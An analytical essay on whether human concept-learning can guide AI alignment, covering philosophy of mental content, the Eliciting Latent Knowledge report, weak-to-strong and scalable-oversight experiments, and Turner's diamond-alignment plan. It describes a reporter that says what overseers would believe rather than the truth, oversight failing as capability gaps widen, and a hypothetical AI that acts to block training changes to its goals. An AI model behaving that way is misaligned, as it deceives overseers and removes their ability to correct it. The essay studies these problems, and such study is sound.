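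Innate drives can stop serving the purposes they evolved for. Chen and Macosko give the example of our taste for calorie-dense food, which helped our ancestors survive and now makes many people ill because processed sugar is cheap. The drive still attaches to sweet things, but sweetness is no longer a reliable sign of food that helps us survive. People who overeat may understand nutrition well, but their knowledge doesn't change the innate reward.

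A reader of *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* pointed out that if the brain changes how it represents something, a predictor that relies on the old representation will become less accurate unless it keeps learning. This matters most for an AI that is improving quickly. People may avoid most of this problem because they keep their everyday concepts when they learn science. A collaborator of Turner's suggested that people use several overlapping ontologies from the start, so their values already extend across them before they learn about cells. If so, a girl who loves her dog needs no special mechanism to keep loving it after a biology lesson.

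It is also unclear whether a predictor should keep learning forever. In Byrnes's sketch of imprinting in geese, the predictor learns what the mother looks like between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, then stops permanently. This keeps the gosling from attaching to something else later, but the predictor would fail if the brain's representation of her changed enough. A predictor that keeps learning can follow such changes, but its corrections come from an innate detector that stays crude.

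A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* wondered whether a learner could escape a drive's influence by separating "she feels pain" from the concept of pain that makes the thought unpleasant. The reader expected regular contact with other people to prevent this by continually retraining the predictors. If so, somebody who saw no human faces for months, even in pictures, might begin to lose the connection. That experiment would be unethical to run, but it would test whether the connection depends on continued retraining.

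Evolution had a long time to adjust whatever keeps human drives attached to roughly suitable concepts. Byrnes believes that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems half a billion years ago. If a generation lasted five years on average, that would be 100 million generations in which animals with badly aimed drives tended to leave fewer descendants. Turner points out that people can plan, unlike evolution, but will have very few attempts with highly capable AI instead of evolution's many. We can't release a large population of such systems into the world and breed from the ones that turn out well.

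## What happens when the learner understands far more than its teacher?

A father points at a spaniel and says "dog". His daughter could take him to mean spaniels, pets, brown things or tails, but she usually settles on something close to dogs, and a few more examples correct most of her mistakes. Her brain already picks out much the same things as his, so he only has to show her which of them he means.

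The third objection to relying on the human case is that people have only ever passed their concepts on to minds like their own. A machine that understood far more than its teachers might find many other patterns in the same few examples. If it settled on a pattern they hadn't meant, they might not understand it well enough to notice.

In Byrnes's account of the brain, a simple steering subsystem guides a much more sophisticated learner, but nobody chose beforehand what the subsystem would teach. A closer comparison would be a layman who gets an expert to act on the layman's own concept of something, as happens whenever somebody buys a gold ring.

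### The customer and the assayer

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech. He thinks of each as a common deciduous tree, so his two concepts are exactly alike. Yet when he says "elm" he is talking about elms, and he would be wrong to call a beech an elm. As with water on Twin Earth, something outside his head must connect the word to the right trees. Here it is other people, because some speakers can tell the trees apart and the rest rely on them.

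Most people who wear a gold wedding ring want it to be gold and not just look like gold, but few of them could test it. They leave that to specialists, so the community as a whole can recognise gold even though most of its members can't. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. He compares words like "gold" to a steamship, which needs a crew, unlike a hammer, which one person can use alone. A word like "chair" doesn't need specialists, since everyone can recognise a chair.

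This seems to answer the objection. A customer who knows no metallurgy can get the gold she wants because someone who understands metals much better can identify it for her. Perhaps people could rely on a superhuman AI in the same way, by telling it to protect diamonds or healthy dogs and letting it work out exactly what those words refer to.

An assayer, who tests metals for a living, needs to know more than chemistry. An 18-carat ring is only three-quarters gold by weight. By a chemist's standard, she could correctly tell the customer that it was an alloy rather than gold, but that wouldn't help the customer. She accepts the ring because she learned the word "gold" as a child, before she studied metals, and she knows how much impurity buyers tolerate. For the same reason, she would reject gold-plated tungsten, which looks like gold and has almost the same density. An expert who had only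 the scientific concept of gold wouldn't know which of these differences from pure gold mattered to the customer.

The assayer must also be willing to answer honestly. Putnam assumes this when he says that buyers and sellers don't need to be able to test gold themselves if fakes are uncommon in their society and anyone in doubt can easily consult an expert. People haven't relied on goodwill alone. English law has regulated the purity of gold since 1300, and a suspicious customer can take her ring to a second assayer.

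Honesty matters less for what a word refers to than for whether people get what they want. If every assayer in the country took bribes to certify fake gold, "gold" would presumably still refer to gold, which is why their certificates would be false. So an AI might know what people mean by "gold" and still not act on that meaning, or not tell them the truth about whether a ring was gold.

The gap in understanding between the jeweller's customer and the assayer is also small. The customer could learn to test gold herself, and she can compare the assayer's verdict with those of assayers who trained elsewhere. If a machine understood more than any person, no course would let a person catch up, and a second opinion from another copy of the same machine would be a weak check.

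### What the frog is looking at

People already understand far more than some of the minds they study, but greater knowledge does not seem to be enough to read a simpler mind's concepts correctly. Biologists, for example, have trouble interpreting a frog's concepts.

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve of frogs while using magnets to move small objects around inside a grey metal hemisphere in front of the eye. The fibres fell into four groups, one of which responded to small, dark, rounded objects. These fibres did not respond to a straight edge or to a colour photograph of flowers and grass waved in front of the eye. They responded strongly when the experimenters moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and both moved together.

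These signals suit an animal that catches insects, and Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers". But a frog will leap at any small object that moves like an insect or a worm, including a bit of dangled meat. It will also starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move.

When the frog snaps, the state in its brain could represent a fly, food or a small moving speck, and which one we choose affects whether the frog ever makes a mistake. If the state means "food", a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, but if it means "small dark moving thing", the frog was right about the pellet and was just unlucky that it wasn't food.

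The simplest theory of mental content, that a mental state represents whatever causes it, fails because it implies that you can never be mistaken about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of glimpsing crumpled paper blowing down the street and taking it for a cat. The paper caused your thought of a cat, so on this theory your concept covers both cats and crumpled paper, and your thought was correct. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the concept becomes a list joined by "or".

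Many philosophers have tried to explain how a mental state can misrepresent the world by appealing to biological function. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts survived and spread by pumping it. Similarly, a mental state could have the function of representing food even when no food is there.

Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but he saw that some ocean bacteria pose a problem for this idea. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. If you hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but we could equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly.

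Dretske's solution was to require learning. He argued that a creature that can keep finding new ways to detect the same thing must be tracking the thing itself, since there is no fixed list of signals it could be tracking instead. Barry Loewer replied that every creature stops learning when it dies, so the list is finite. Dretske later dropped the learning requirement for representation in general, but kept it for the kind of content that can explain behaviour.

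In 1990 Fodor argued that natural selection couldn't settle whether a frog's internal state represents insects or small dark moving things. Nearly every small dark moving thing in a frog's pond was an insect, so frogs that snapped at either would have eaten the same meals and left the same number of descendants. On Fodor's own theory, a concept is about the cause that its other causes depend on. Crumpled paper makes you think of cats only because cats do, and cats would still make you think of cats if paper never had, so the concept is about cats. Insects set off the frog's state only because they are small, dark and moving, so on this theory the state represents small dark moving things.

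Ruth Millikan looks instead at the systems that use the state. The frog's prey-catching system spread because it fed frogs, and it fed them only when there was food where they snapped. She concludes that the state means "frog food". One objection is that her method seems to make the content too specific, since an infected fly, or a healthy one with a crow nearby, wouldn't have helped a frog's ancestors either. Karen Neander objects that theories like Millikan's don't fit the science of vision, which holds that a brain represents visible features such as size and movement before anything invisible such as nutrition.

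*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists over a dozen attempts to answer Fodor's indeterminacy objection and reports a consensus that none is convincing, though it singles out Millikan's and one other as the best. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls indeterminacy the main objection to function-based theories.

### Honouring a simpler mind's concepts

Suppose a kind biologist wants to give her frog whatever it is trying to get. The theories would lead her to do very different things:

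| If the frog's state means | She could give the frog | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | A screen with moving dots | The frog would snap all day and starve |
| Frog food | Nutrients through a tube | The frog would thrive and never need to snap |
| Fly | Live flies | The frog would eat well, but worms wouldn't count |

She has plenty of facts about frogs. She knows more about optics and nutrition than the frog ever will, and this knowledge gives her more candidates to choose from. A person who knew only what the frog can detect couldn't ask whether it wanted protein.

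Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows the same difficulty more vividly. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red. They enjoy seeing it, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the brain state that red produces means something like "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski thinks it obviously means "red", and points out that if you planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly go towards it.

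Carolyn Price, who defends Millikan's approach, replies that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than watching the sun come up. Two superior beings could know the complete history of the kimu's brain state and still interpret it differently. One who agreed with Price might fence off the valley, block out the sunrise, and believe it had given the kimu what they really wanted. One who agreed with Pietroski might paint the valley red and get all the kimu killed.

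A superior mind should find a person's concepts more definite than a frog's. A man who bought a gilded ring would say that this wasn't what he meant by gold, and his complaint is evidence about his concept that a frog can't provide. People also keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, as Dretske required, and they can ask an assayer whether something is gold.

But the machine can learn this only about distinctions we are able to make. The diamond buyers who had never come across a laboratory-grown stone had not yet settled whether they wanted any diamond crystal or only one formed in the ground. A machine that drew a distinction we couldn't understand might find that nothing in our behaviour favoured one side of it. Like the biologist, it would then have several interpretations that fit everything we had ever done.

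Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply similar theories of content to AI in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask how a language model's internal states could be about anything in the world when it has learned only from text. They compare the problem to learning Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary, which explains every word with more Chinese words. They propose that some models have states that refer to things, particularly models trained further on people's ratings of their answers, because that training gives them the right sort of causal history. They don't claim that such models understand language.

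If that history fixes what a model's states are about, the frog dispute applies to models too. Training keeps whatever earned good ratings. When a model learns to say that a dog in a story is in pain, the state behind its answer may have the function of tracking pain or of tracking what raters call pain. Where the raters are always right, tracking either one earns the same ratings, just as tracking flies and tracking specks got the frog the same meals.

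### The translator and the simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this ambiguity into an engineering problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery.

The system's predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond still seems safe at the end. But some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might leave a perfect fake on the pedestal, and the predicted video would look the same as if the diamond were still there.

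The predictor must represent the swap, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. So the designers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for plans they understand. The designers train the reporter on those answers and hope it will also answer honestly about plans people don't understand.

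To see what might go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that people and the predictor both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. A person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with options such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

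The reporter could then learn either of two methods. A direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and reports which of the person's options matches its position. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Their answers would compare like this:

| What happens | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? | Can people supply the right answer? |
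|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | No |

Only cases like the first two can appear in training. The simulator and the translator give the same answers there, so they have the same training error, and the data give no reason to prefer the honest translator. If the people who supply the answers ever make a mistake, the simulator will have the lower training error, because it will copy the mistake and the translator won't.

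A child could also learn either what is true or what her parents believe. As long as she knows roughly what they know, the difference is small, and she can often work out what they would think by thinking about the question herself. As she learns things they don't know, her own answers will differ from theirs more often. Many teenagers tell their parents what they want to hear, but parents' own experience of being teenagers helps them notice.

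Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would separate the two methods. One person could operate the vault while trying to fool another, then give the correct answers, because she would know what she had done. This would rule out a reporter that imitates the person watching, but not one that reasons as well as possible with human concepts, since that reporter could work out any trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach the operator more science, but the predictor might learn things that would take far more computing power to teach her.

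They also considered searching for the changes to a person's world model that would most improve her predictions, and having her adopt them. The best resulting model might no longer include familiar variables such as "diamond" and "robber". She could then predict the video as well as the machine but be unable to say whether her diamond was safe. This is the same ontology identification problem, with the new ontology now in her mind.

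Another approach is to penalise the dishonest method directly. Designers could choose the reporter with the lowest total of:

score = error on the training answers + penalty × complexity

Both reporters have the same error, so the complexity penalty decides between them. The simulator seems to need a whole model of how a person thinks, while the translator needs only to locate a few human concepts in the predictor. With a small predictor, the translator should be simpler, so the penalty should favour it. But the translator may have to become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, which stays the same size. At some size the simulator would then become the simpler of the two, and the penalty may start to favour it even though it is the wrong reporter.

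A limit on computing time looked more promising to them, because the translator can reuse the predictor's computation. They found ways a dishonest reporter could still win, but couldn't rule out that some training data would give the translator a lasting advantage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's internal state. A simulator could satisfy this by using that state as a source of random numbers. It would use them to pick one of the situations a person might consider consistent with the video, then answer as if that situation were real.

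None of this shows that training would produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal if they could describe one plausible way it would fail. They thought it reasonable at first sight to expect a reporter to translate, since the predictor already has the information. They also thought an AI was unlikely to reason purely in alien physics, and worried more about messy world models that don't correspond neatly to human ones at any scale.

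### Knowing when to stop

In 2022, researchers responding to the report asked what would follow if somebody solved the problem. They imagined a method that starts with a question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and correct answers for an easy set of cases that people can judge perfectly. The method then has to find a reporter that meets two conditions:

- Safety: the reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, though it may answer no when the truth is yes.
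- Generalization: the reporter answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A reporter that always answers no is perfectly safe, and one that answers at random will answer yes in some new case. A reporter that meets both conditions has correctly answered at least one new case that people could not check.

Because the reporter is safe, its new yes is correct, so the researchers can add that case to the easy set, train another predictor and look for another reporter. Combining the old and new reporters and accepting a yes from either is still safe. As long as the researchers can keep finding predictors that compute something useful about the remaining cases, they can continue until they have a reporter that answers every case correctly.

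They found it hard to believe that a few thousand answers about diamonds in ordinary vaults would produce correct rulings on situations nobody had imagined. They argued that people extend their concepts to unfamiliar situations according to their goals. At a paragliding event, for instance, the organisers needed to separate licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, and a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the local licence. The organisers could reasonably have classified the visitor in several ways, and they chose one by considering what the distinction was for. The easy answers about diamonds contain no information about purposes, so it is unclear where the reporter could have got it.

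One of the researchers gave a better example in the discussion that followed. Suppose a robotic surgeon could turn a dog into its mirror image. Its organs would all work, and an examination would find nothing obviously wrong. But many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, so the dog would starve on food made for ordinary dogs. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness wouldn't understand why. The owner of a diamond in a vault, by contrast, would lose nothing if the diamond were turned into its mirror image.

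A reporter trained on ordinary dogs would have learned that moving or rotating a dog doesn't affect its health. It would somehow have to treat reflection differently from moving or rotating for dogs, but not for diamonds. The researcher concluded that the reporter would need to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds.

The example is partly about facts, because a machine that knew enough biochemistry could predict that the dog would starve. An honest reporter would warn the owner if she asked whether the dog would be able to eat, but she asked only whether it would be healthy. "Healthy" could mean "has working organs" or "can go on living normally". The two meanings gave the same answer for every dog in the training set, much as "speck" and "fly" did for the frog, so she never had any reason to say which she meant.

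Some readers objected that repeating a calculation can't create information, so anything the final reporter knows must already follow from the first set of answers. The researcher agreed, but replied that the rounds might be steps in a single very long inference, and that nobody had shown how much follows from the first answers. Another reader pointed out that each round might add only something trivial. For example, a reporter that sorts essays by topic could learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay, and so improve forever without learning about any new topic.

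Errors are a more practical problem. One reader considered a vault with 20 on-off controls, which has about a million possible settings. If half of them are safe, the reporters are wrong once in 1,024 new cases, and each round adds one case, they will have approved roughly 500 unsafe settings by the end. The researcher accepted that perfect safety was unrealistic and suggested weakening the condition, though a reporter that makes rare mistakes can't be used to extend itself very far.

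The best objection was that the argument changes the question. It begins with cases that have a clear answer, then relies on it being absurd for a reporter to rule on cases that don't. A reader suggested letting the reporter answer "ambiguous" in cases such as when the diamond is taken apart and reassembled at the molecular level, and having the AI choose plans whose outcomes are clearly fine. This would avoid many of the awkward cases, but not the mirror-image dog, which might not look ambiguous to the reporter or the owner.

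The researchers said they had not found a proof that the method was impossible. They also noted that people reliably learn one another's concepts from very few examples. We would expect this if teacher and pupil share most of their purposes as well as their perceptions. For example, the father who pointed at the spaniel didn't have to explain that a dog should be able to eat.

### Weak teachers and strong students

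Researchers can't yet test a student that understands more than all of humanity, but they can train a stronger model on a weaker one's answers. In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known experiments of this kind. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, on which it made many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. If the larger model had only copied the small one, it would have done no better at the task.

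They measured the result by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the large model's score when it trains on correct answers instead of the teacher's. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, then the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

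Burns and colleagues used models ranging from about the level of GPT-2 to GPT-4, a difference of several powers of ten in training compute. On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model taught it. When they also rewarded GPT-4 for staying confident in its own answers where it disagreed with its teacher, it recovered nearly 80 per cent.

These are good results for such a weak teacher. The student seems to have used the faulty labels mainly to work out which task it was meant to do, then relied on what it already knew. Similarly, a child whose father once calls a fox a dog still learns what dogs are.

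The method did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to human values. There the students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. That might be because people's preferences are noisy, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to teach an AI what people care about.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments also differ from the real problem. GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of human writing, including many discussions of the sort of task it was learning, so it probably had the right concepts before the weak teacher began. A future machine might have to learn some tasks without examples of people doing them well. It might also be much better at predicting its teachers' mistakes than GPT-4 was at predicting a small model's. If so, copying those mistakes would be an easy way to fit the labels, and training would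 produce something like the human simulator.

Later work tried to do without the teacher's answers. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had language models search for labels that were consistent with one another and that each model could predict from the other labelled examples, then trained the models on those labels. On several standard tasks this worked about as well as training on correct labels. They also had a model guess from a blog post whether the writer was a man or a woman, a task that models do better than people. People are right about 60 per cent of the time, and the model reached about 80 per cent without learning from any human guesses.

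That result exceeds the human level in a narrow way, and it suggests that human labels can limit a capable model's performance. But the method finds concepts that are already prominent in the model. It did no better than chance at finding an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. So the method doesn't let a person choose an unusual concept, and choosing one may be necessary to tie the model's concepts to the things people intend.

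Also in 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how quickly oversight fails as the gap between overseer and model widens. They had weaker language models try to oversee stronger ones in four games, then used the results to estimate success rates for larger gaps, allowing for chains in which each model helps to oversee a slightly stronger one. They measured the gap on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91 per cent. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52 per cent of the time in a debating game and between 9 and 14 per cent in the other three, which included finding a hidden flaw in computer code. The games test whether an overseer can catch a stronger model misbehaving, not whether it can teach one a concept, but the results are relevant to teaching because a teacher who can't detect a wrong concept has little chance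 of correcting it.

The largest gap in these experiments is therefore between a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4, and people could check every answer because they understood the tasks better than the teacher did. In a related design, people without specialist knowledge train or question a model, and experts who know more than the model then mark its answers. The model in the blog experiment did better than people, but the researchers could still score its guesses about the writers' gender because the writers had stated it. All these tests depend on someone who has the right answer, and there might be no such person if a machine understood more than everyone.

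## What is an existence proof worth without a mechanism?

Designers who can't check a machine's concepts would like to copy a method that already works. Human development seems to include one, because something in it gives people lasting motives about dogs and friends.

One woman who cares about her dog disproves the claim that no physical mind can care about anything beyond its own sensations. But her example doesn't show how to build another such mind, what resources that would take, how often the attempt would fail, or whether the same approach would work in a much more capable mind.

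### A game the first player can always win

In mathematics, a proof that something exists is constructive if it produces the thing or a method for finding it. A non-constructive proof shows only that the thing exists. Mathematicians have found proofs of both kinds for the board game Hex.

Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect her own pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. The game can't end in a draw, because only a complete chain of the opponent's stones can stop a player from connecting her sides.

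In Hex on a board three cells wide, the first player can win by taking the centre. *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza, 2026) explains that two empty cells then link the centre to each of her sides. Whenever her opponent takes one cell of a pair, she takes the other, so she connects her sides with three stones. This proof is constructive, since anyone who reads it can use it to win.

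The mathematician John Nash found an argument that covers boards of every size. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) sets it out roughly like this:

1. Hex is finite, has no draws and involves no luck or hidden information, so one of the players must have a winning strategy.
2. Suppose it is the second player.
3. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow the second player's strategy herself. If the strategy ever called for a cell she already held, she could place a stone anywhere else.
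4. An extra stone never hurts her, so she would win.
5. The two players can't both be certain to win, so the second player has no winning strategy and the first player must have one.

The argument doesn't even show where to put the first stone. In step 3 the stone could go anywhere, but only under an assumption that turned out to be false.

Finding actual winning strategies for Hex has taken decades. In 2010 a program from the University of Alberta's computer Hex research group could work out the result of every opening move in 10 minutes on a 7 by 7 board and in 30 hours on an 8 by 8 board. A single opening on a 9 by 9 board could take it a month. The group finished the 9 by 9 board in 2012, and showed in 2013 that opening in the centre wins on a 10 by 10 board. The smallest of the classic boards is 11 by 11, and *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020)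 describes the winning strategy as unknown for every size above 10. Even small boards can take years to understand. Someone conjectured in 2004 that the shortest chain the first player can guarantee on a 5 by 5 board has seven stones, but a proof was not published until 2026, by Casco and colleagues.

The human case gives us billions of working examples to study, whereas nobody has ever seen a perfect strategy for a large Hex board. But the human case covers only minds about as capable as ours, while Nash's proof holds for a board of any size.

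### Was it hard for evolution?

People who accept that something is possible often infer that it can't be very hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned this way about intelligence. He argued that since evolution produced it without foresight, engineers should manage it too, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before people achieved it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in this argument. Intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or it might need so much luck that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Either way, everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. They call this an observation selection effect, and it means that our existence may reveal very little about how hard we were to produce.

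The effect covers only what observers need in order to exist. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as a contrast. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on all planets with observers or on only 1 per cent of them. We then learn that it evolved on Earth:

P(we find it, if common) ÷ P(we find it, if rare) = 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100

So we should now think it 100 times as likely to be common as rare. For intelligence, both probabilities are 1, because observers always find intelligence on their own planet. The ratio is then 1, so we learn nothing about whether intelligence is common or rare.

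This calculation assumes that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers. Some philosophers add a rule that favours theories on which more observers exist. Under that rule, our existence multiplies the odds that intelligence is easy to evolve, rather than hard, by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who followed the rule would happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, even if other evidence pointed strongly the other way. They treat the choice between the two approaches as unsettled.

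I think the selection effect applies to only part of the human case. A species whose members cared only about their own sensations might never cooperate well enough to do science. If so, any species that discusses this question will find that its members care about external things, however unlikely evolution was to make them care. The human case is still an existence proof, but the selection effect weakens the inference that a designer starting from nothing would soon find a method.

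It has less bearing on how reliably the method works once a genome contains it. Well over 100 million babies are born each year, and nearly all who survive come to care about particular people. A civilisation could presumably get by with a lower success rate, so the high rate is evidence that human development is reliable, at least with human genes and a human upbringing.

Other species also provide evidence. Shulman and Bostrom put weight on abilities that evolved separately in several lineages, since observers are only guaranteed to find an ability in their own ancestry. Octopuses use tools, and their last common ancestor with us was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows care for their young and keep long-term mates, and their lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago. But if Byrnes is right that the earliest vertebrates already had simple learning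 and steering subsystems, crows and people inherited the basic mechanism from a common ancestor, and it may have evolved there by luck. Humans are also the only species we know of whose motives have survived an ontological shift such as learning that their mates are made of atoms.

An existence proof is also a poor guide to how much computation a result requires. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that re-running the evolution of nervous systems in a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. They couldn't say whether shortcuts would reduce this by 5 orders of magnitude or by 25. Engineers have since built very capable AI systems without re-running evolution, which is a reason to hope that human-like caring won't require it either. But engineers could measure capability, for example by how well a network predicts text,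 and they have no such measure for caring about the right thing.

### Birds, the Sun and the Wright brothers

Turner and Pope argue from the example of people, and their readers disagreed about how useful an unexplained example is. One compared it to announcing that nuclear forces hold a lot of untapped energy, which is true, but the energy is untapped because nobody has found a good way to tap it. A defender replied that people had worked hard on nuclear energy but hardly at all on how human values form. The defender said that most researchers name some difference between people and AI and stop there, and added that the inventors of aircraft studied birds even though aircraft don't fly like them.

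The sceptic had a point, because a mechanism can be well understood and still be no use to an engineer. The Sun has always been an existence proof for fusion power, and physicists worked out its main reactions in the late 1930s, but no fusion reactor yet supplies a power grid. The Sun's mass holds its fuel together, which nobody can copy, so reactor designers need temperatures about ten times higher than those in its core. Turner similarly listed the possibility that the genome had solved the problem in a way we can't copy.

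Another reader thought many people had already considered how humans come to treat one another well and concluded that the reasons wouldn't carry over to AI. For instance, people have roughly equal power, and they often treat animals, which have much less, badly. The reply was that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles of bird flight made far more powerful machines possible. Without an exact, step-by-step understanding of how people come to care, nobody can say that the mechanism won't work in a superhuman mind.

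That is correct, but without the same understanding nobody can say that it will work, either. In flight, engineers can do the calculation:

lift = constant × air density × wing area × speed²

If you double every dimension of a bird, its weight goes up eight times but its wing area only four times, so it has to fly about 1.4 times as fast to stay in the air. An engineer who knows this can work out what a machine of any size needs, and can see that flapping won't provide it. No one has an equation like this for caring about a dog. One participant in the discussion had never seen such a step-by-step explanation for anything in human psychology.

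Readers also disputed what the Wright brothers had learned from birds. One cited an encyclopedia's account, in which Wilbur Wright noticed that birds roll by changing the angle of their wingtips but couldn't think how to reproduce this until he idly twisted a cardboard box.

The Wright brothers' letters give mixed evidence about whether they learned any mechanism of flight from birds. In 1899 Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian Institution that he believed human flight was possible, and that birds were simply very well-trained gymnasts. He was using birds as an existence proof to justify starting work. In May 1900 he told the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. But the brothers had already flown a kite with wings that twisted, so the letter doesn't show whether the observation or the design came first. In 1941 Orville wrote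 that he couldn't think of anything they had first learned from birds. He compared learning from birds to learning a trick from a magician, since you notice how it works only once you know what to look for.

Orville was remembering events from four decades earlier, and he overlooked an indirect influence from birds. The brothers took the curved wing from earlier experimenters such as Otto Lilienthal, who had studied storks. But when their gliders produced less lift than published figures predicted, they tested up to 200 small model wings in a wind tunnel. Birds gave them confidence and perhaps a clue about balance, but they got the numbers they needed from these tests. If the same holds for AI, studying people might suggest what to look for in a network, but researchers would still have to experiment on networks.

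### A recipe for an AI that values diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner tried to turn the human example into a training method. He describes how simple training techniques might produce an AI that makes many real diamonds. He accepts that this AI might kill everyone, because he is only testing whether designers can steer an AI at all, and he chose diamonds to avoid having to define human values. He expects many details to be wrong, and thinks advanced AI will more likely come from language models than from the robot he describes.

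The plan uses the vocabulary of shard theory, in which a shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A person might have a shard that makes her want pretzels when she sees a bag of them, and at no other time. The training goes like this:

1. A large network learns to predict pictures, text and other data, with more about diamonds than usual. It then learns to move a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. By the end it should have a concept of diamond much like ours.
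2. The designers reward the robot for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, some chairs or a shiny white object. Only the diamond concept separates the rewarded cases from the rest, so the training should attach the robot's behaviour to that concept.
3. The tasks get harder, from walking across a room to winning at chess and solving mazes. Each one ends with a diamond and a reward. Other shards form, but the diamond shard should grow strongest because diamonds are present at every reward.
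4. The AI comes to understand its own training. It sees that some future changes would make it care less about diamonds, predicts that fewer diamonds would result, and takes steps to prevent those changes.
5. Its shards, which by now include weaker ones for power, reward, games and human approval, settle their conflicts by agreeing on a single stable set of goals in which diamonds come first.

During the third stage the designers also offer the AI gambles. They penalise it for taking two guaranteed diamonds and reward it for taking a 50 per cent chance of five, which yields 2.5 on average. This should make it want more diamonds instead of being satisfied with a few.

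The plan addresses the worry that a smarter AI will replace the diamond concept with an alien one. Turner argues that the existing concept already earns reward, so each reward strengthens the AI's reliance on it and leaves little to gain from a rival concept. He calls this job security for the concept. He also thinks the AI would steer towards typical diamonds, as people do, so it might never need to decide whether a stray carbon atom in a gas counts.

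But Turner lists the central problem of ontology identification among his open questions. The AI might think of itself as a robot, then discover that it is a program running on many servers. He asks whether its desire to be near diamonds would still work when "near" no longer has an obvious meaning for it. In people, something lets such desires survive new knowledge, and the plan has no step that reproduces it.

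### Glitter and second thoughts

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted the plan would work. He thought training focused on diamonds would produce a rather stupid robot, and that any training hard enough to make it think would also reward other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that chess and mazes require thought, but agreed that the AI would pick up other goals.

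Soares also expected near-misses. The AI might come to value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to a diamond, rather than the existence of diamonds. Turner asked why it would value these instead of diamonds, rather than in addition to them. He called a badly formed diamond shard one of the main ways he expected the story to go wrong, but he thought fairly simple precautions could plausibly prevent it.

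Experiments on small agents support both of them. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran to the end anyway. It did this less often if they had put the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels, a precaution much like Turner's swapping in of sapphires. But the experimenters knew which near-miss to rule out, and designers can't include an example that rules out a near-miss they haven't thought of.

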